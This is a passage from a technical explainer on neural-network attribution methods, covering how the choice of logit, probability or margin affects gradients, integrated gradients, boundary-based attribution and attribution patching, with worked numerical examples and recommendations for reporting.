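where *c* is the leading answer, *k* runs over its rivals and *z* is a logit. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent result for Grad-CAM, a method that draws heatmaps from gradients inside an image classifier. Each rival counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose the leader has a probability of 50% and its rivals have 30% and 20%. A feature that raises the leader's margin over the runner-up by 1 nat scores 0.15, while one that raises its margin over the third answer by 2 nats scores 0.20. The second feature ranks first, although it has no effect on the top-two margin.

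Rankings based on a single logit are even less reliable. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that a network can add the same input-dependent term to every logit without changing any probability. The term changes each logit's gradient, so a feature can score highly without affecting the decision. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by adding such a term to an image classifier's logits. Heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball became badly distorted when computed from the soccer ball class's logit, but stayed the same when computed from its probability.

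Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for this reason, but suggest logits for methods whose gradients vanish when the model is confident. The signed margin avoids both problems because a term added to every logit cancels out and no factor shrinks the gradient.

Readers can't always tell which output a published score explains. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities. Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM software that used probabilities even though the original method uses logits.

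### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even for a feature that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if *x* were 0. Researchers call this flattening "saturation".

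Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input *x*, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where *F* is the output to explain and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives a score of 1.

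The feature scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by a sum over steps, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the computed scores add up to this difference. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of it.

#### Where the score comes from

If *F* is a probability, the factor p(1 − p) applies at every point on the path. Suppose the margin rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 10 nats at the input, and the model responds only to feature A in the first half and only to feature B in the second. Each feature adds 5 nats, so both score 5 when the margin is explained. When the probability is explained, A scores 0.493 and B scores 0.007. The choice between probability and margin can therefore change how features rank within one input even when there are only two answers, unlike with plain gradients.

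The baseline determines where the path crosses the decision boundary. If the margin rises steadily from −5 to 5, 47% of the probability score comes from the middle fifth of the path, where the model is within 1 nat of a tie. This concentration near the boundary is reasonable for explaining what moved the model from one answer to the other, but less suitable for explaining why the model is so confident.

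Completeness also changes how scores compare between inputs. The next table assumes that the model is undecided at the baseline.

| Margin at the input | Plain gradient factor, p(1 − p) | Total integrated gradient of probability | Total integrated gradient of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.50 | 10 |

Averages of plain probability gradients give the most weight to inputs near the boundary, while averages of integrated gradients with this baseline give them the least. A reader who knows only that a study explained probabilities can't tell whether its averages gave inputs near the boundary more weight or less.

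#### Saturation in the logits

Explaining a logit doesn't prevent saturation, because the logit itself can level off along the path. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an early paper on the method, found that activations inside an image classifier hardly changed over the last part of the path, as a dimmed image approached full brightness.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this flat stretch contributes. For 2,500 ImageNet photographs, they split the path where the correct label's logit had completed 90% of its rise. In the classifier Inception-v3, this point came 28% of the way along on average. The rest of the path produced only a tenth of the rise, but its vector of scores was about 2.5 times as long as the first part's. This is possible because positive and negative scores cancel in the total.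 For example, two pixels with scores of 3 and −2.9 add only 0.1 to the total, but both would stand out in a heatmap.

The scores from the flat stretch were also less useful. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores and compared the damage when they started with the highest-ranked pixels and when they started with the lowest. In Inception-v3, the difference was 0.28 for scores from the first part of the path, 0.16 for the flat stretch and 0.25 for the whole path. The three sets of scores ranked the same way in two other classifiers. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path and, if it levels off, comparing the usual whole-path scores with those from the first part.

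Others have changed how the method weights points along the path or how it chooses the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives more weight to the part of the path where the logit changes fastest, which it calls the decision region. This region may not contain the decision boundary, because a logit can rise steeply while its answer is already far ahead of the alternatives or still far behind them. *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path that leaves the flat area sooner.

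### Attribution from the nearest boundary

Another approach uses the decision boundary itself as the reference. In a linear classifier with two labels, the direction perpendicular to the boundary shows how much each feature counts towards the decision. But a neural network's boundary has many segments, and the gradient at an input may not be perpendicular to any nearby segment.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, proposed two methods that use the point nearest the input where the model's label changes. The boundary-based saliency map takes the gradient at that point instead of at the input. Boundary-based integrated gradients uses the point as the baseline, so the path covers only the region between the boundary and the input. This also avoids choosing a colour for the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel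 always scores zero because it doesn't change along the path, which is a problem when the photograph shows a black dog.

One test of these methods used 1,500 ImageNet photographs, each with a box drawn around the object. In a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the share of attribution inside the box was 0.54 for boundary-based integrated gradients and 0.50 for the ordinary version. In a classifier trained to resist attacks, the shares were 0.74 and 0.65. Using only the gradient at the boundary point was no better than using the gradient at the input (0.47 for both in the standard classifier), so a single segment of the boundary doesn't seem to provide enough information.

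This evidence shows that the scores are more concentrated on the object, but it doesn't necessarily show what the model used. A classifier may rely on the background, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many boxes were too large or missed relevant objects.

#### Dependence on the boundary search

An exact search is impractical in large networks, so Wang and colleagues ran several adversarial attacks and kept the closest point found within a time limit. A different attack may find a different point, with different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that a baseline made by an adversarial attack can introduce artefacts. Each score is multiplied by the change in its feature, so a pixel that the attack did not change scores zero even if the model relies on it.

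The choice of output matters here too. If the researcher explains the margin between the answers on either side of the boundary, the scores add up to the input's margin, because the margin at the baseline is zero. Wang and colleagues instead explain the leading answer's logit, which can give a total with the wrong sign. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an attack changes the logits of answers A, B and C from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. The model switches from C to B, although C's logit has risen. The scores for C's logit would therefore add up to a negative number, as though the image's features had counted against C. C's probability falls from 35.6% to 33.8%, and its margin over B falls from 0.05 to −0.05, so the scores for either would add up to a positive number.

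#### A later comparison

Zhu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, also compared the methods on three image classifiers. The insertion test adds pixels back in order of importance, and a higher score means the model recovered its answer sooner. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first, and a lower score means the model lost its answer sooner.

| | Insertion, ordinary | Insertion, boundary-based | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, boundary-based |
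|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| VGG16 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.025 | 0.039 |

The boundary-based version did better on insertion but worse on deletion in all three. It was also about 18 times slower for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The evidence for an advantage is therefore mixed, and neither study shows whether any advantage depends on an image's margin. Both studies tested only image classifiers.

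### Attribution patching

Gradients can also estimate the results of activation patching, which would otherwise take a separate run for each component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that estimates every patch's effect at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

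where *a* is the component's activation in the run to be patched, a′ is its activation in the other run and *M* is the output measure. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It is a first-order estimate, which means that it assumes the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from *a* to a′.

#### Saturated attention

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this assumption can make the method miss important components, especially in attention. An attention head scores each earlier token using a "query" from the current position and a "key" from the earlier one, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. When a patch changes only one key, that token's weight follows the same curve as *p*.

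Suppose a token's attention weight is 99.3%, equivalent to a lead of 5 nats over all the other tokens combined, and a patch lowers its attention score by 10 nats. The weight falls to 0.7%, a drop of 98.7 percentage points. The first-order estimate multiplies the 10 nats by the slope at the starting point, 0.0066, which gives 6.6 points, about a fifteenth of the true drop. A patch could therefore redirect nearly all of the head's attention and still get a low attribution score.

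The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it recovered many of the missed components.

A component can also go undetected because its effects nearly cancel. If it adds 1 nat to the margin directly and removes 0.9 through later layers, the true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the amount removed by 10% would shrink the estimate to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They worry more about missed components than about false alarms, since researchers can check the top-ranked components by patching them.

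Even a real ablation can fail to reveal a component's influence in attention. According to *GIM* (2025), weakening one important attention score lets the softmax shift its weight to others, which masks the first score's influence. If two tokens carry the same information, the head may produce nearly the same output after losing either one.

#### The output scale

The final softmax causes the same kind of error as a saturated attention weight. Suppose a patch lowers the margin from 5 nats to −5 in a network that is linear up to the logits.

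| Output explained | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Signed margin | −10 | −10 |
| Log-probability | −5.0 | −0.067 |
| Probability | −0.987 | −0.066 |

Kramár and colleagues used log-probability. They note that the logit difference may suit attribution patching better because it is linear in the final logits, but that it depends on which other answer the researcher chooses.

#### Checking and correcting the estimate

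Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the output's second derivatives to estimate the error in the first-order estimate. If δ is the change in the activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, the main part of the error is ½ δᵀHδ. The reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score around 1 or above suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate.

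In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the suggested cutoff of 0.3 for flagging estimates. Adding the error term moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the cutoff flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

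The correction usually helped, but for Pythia-410M on a task of choosing between names, it raised the average error on the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%. When Llama-3.1-8B recalled facts, the error was 53% without a correction and still 49% with five steps.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network after the patched component, but the final softmax must cause some of it because they explained the log-probability of the right token. In a perfectly linear network with two answers, a patch that shifts the margin by *s* nats would have a reliability score of p|s|/2, where *p* is the right token's probability. For a confident model, any shift above about 0.6 nats would push the score past the 0.3 cutoff even though the estimated margin shift was exactly right. Computing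 the reliability score for the signed margin would separate errors inside the network from those caused by the output scale.

A gradient taken halfway between the two activations, as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's analysis of patching, cancels the quadratic part of the error. But the halfway point differs for each component, so computing the exact gradient there for every component loses much of the method's speed.

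### Near-ties between features

Features with nearly equal attribution scores can swap ranks after a small change, much as an input near a decision boundary can switch class. If removing the top-ranked word of a text would lower the margin by 1 nat and removing the second would lower it by 0.9, an edit elsewhere in the text that changes the two scores by slightly different amounts can reverse their order. If the second word's score were 0.2, the same edit would probably leave the order unchanged. Frequent changes at the top of a ranking can therefore mean that the scores are unstable, or only that the leading features were nearly tied.

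In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (April 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured how often editing a text changes which word has the highest attribution score. They scored each word by how much removing it lowered the probability of the model's chosen label, then edited the text, for example by swapping letters or deleting words, and scored the words again. Across 64,800 cases, the top word changed 47.0% of the time in two encoder models (BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once) and 12.5% of the time in four decoder models from the Qwen and Llama families.

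They did not measure the gap between the top two words or the model's margin before the edit, so we can't tell from the results how much of the difference comes from near-ties. The rates hardly changed when they kept only cases where the model's label stayed the same. This rules out label changes as the explanation, but a label can stay the same whether the margin is 0.2 nats or 10. The encoders' top five words also changed more than the decoders' did. The overlap between the sets before and after the edit was 0.60 to 0.62 for encoders and 0.85 to 0.89 for decoders, where 1 means identical sets. The instability therefore wasn't limited to the top two words, although the fifth and sixth words can also be nearly tied.

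Some details are consistent with near-ties for the top score. The encoders' rates were highest on full-length film reviews, at about 60%, and a longer text has more words that could score almost as high as the top word. Deleting words changed the encoders' top word in 83% of cases, but the edits deleted only 5, 10 or 20% of the words, so they would have removed the top word itself only about 12% of the time. However, the published formula compares the top words' positions, so some of these changes may be the same word in a new position.

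A large margin can also affect this measure by creating ties. If the model is so confident that several probabilities round to the same value, those words tie exactly. Zhang and colleagues broke ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so a very confident model could keep the same top word only because of that rule. Apart from ties, a large margin doesn't make two words more likely to swap places, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. The comparison also mixes architecture with size, since the encoders had 110 to 125 million parameters and the decoders had 7 to 70 billion.

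Testing the near-tie explanation would require sorting the texts by the gap between their top two scores, divided by how much an ordinary edit changes that gap. If encoders and decoders had similar rates at equal gaps, near-ties would explain most of the difference. The same check is useful for circuits, where a cutoff decides which components to include. On one GPT-2 task, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads, and that their correction helped mainly with heads close to the cutoff.

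### What to report

Researchers who report attribution scores should state which output the scores explain: one answer's logit, probability, or log-probability, or the margin between two named answers. For integrated gradients, they should also give the baseline and the model's output there, since both affect where on the path the scores come from. For attribution patching, they should list the components they confirmed by actual patching. If they claim that one feature is the most important, they should report the gap between its score and the second-highest.

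Reports should give each input's margin alongside its scores, so that readers can tell whether a low score measured in probability means a weak effect on the margin or a confident model. Averages are easier to interpret when they are in nats and calculated separately for each range of margins. In the earlier example, separate averages would show that feature A affects only the inputs near the boundary and feature B only those far from it, which neither overall average shows.
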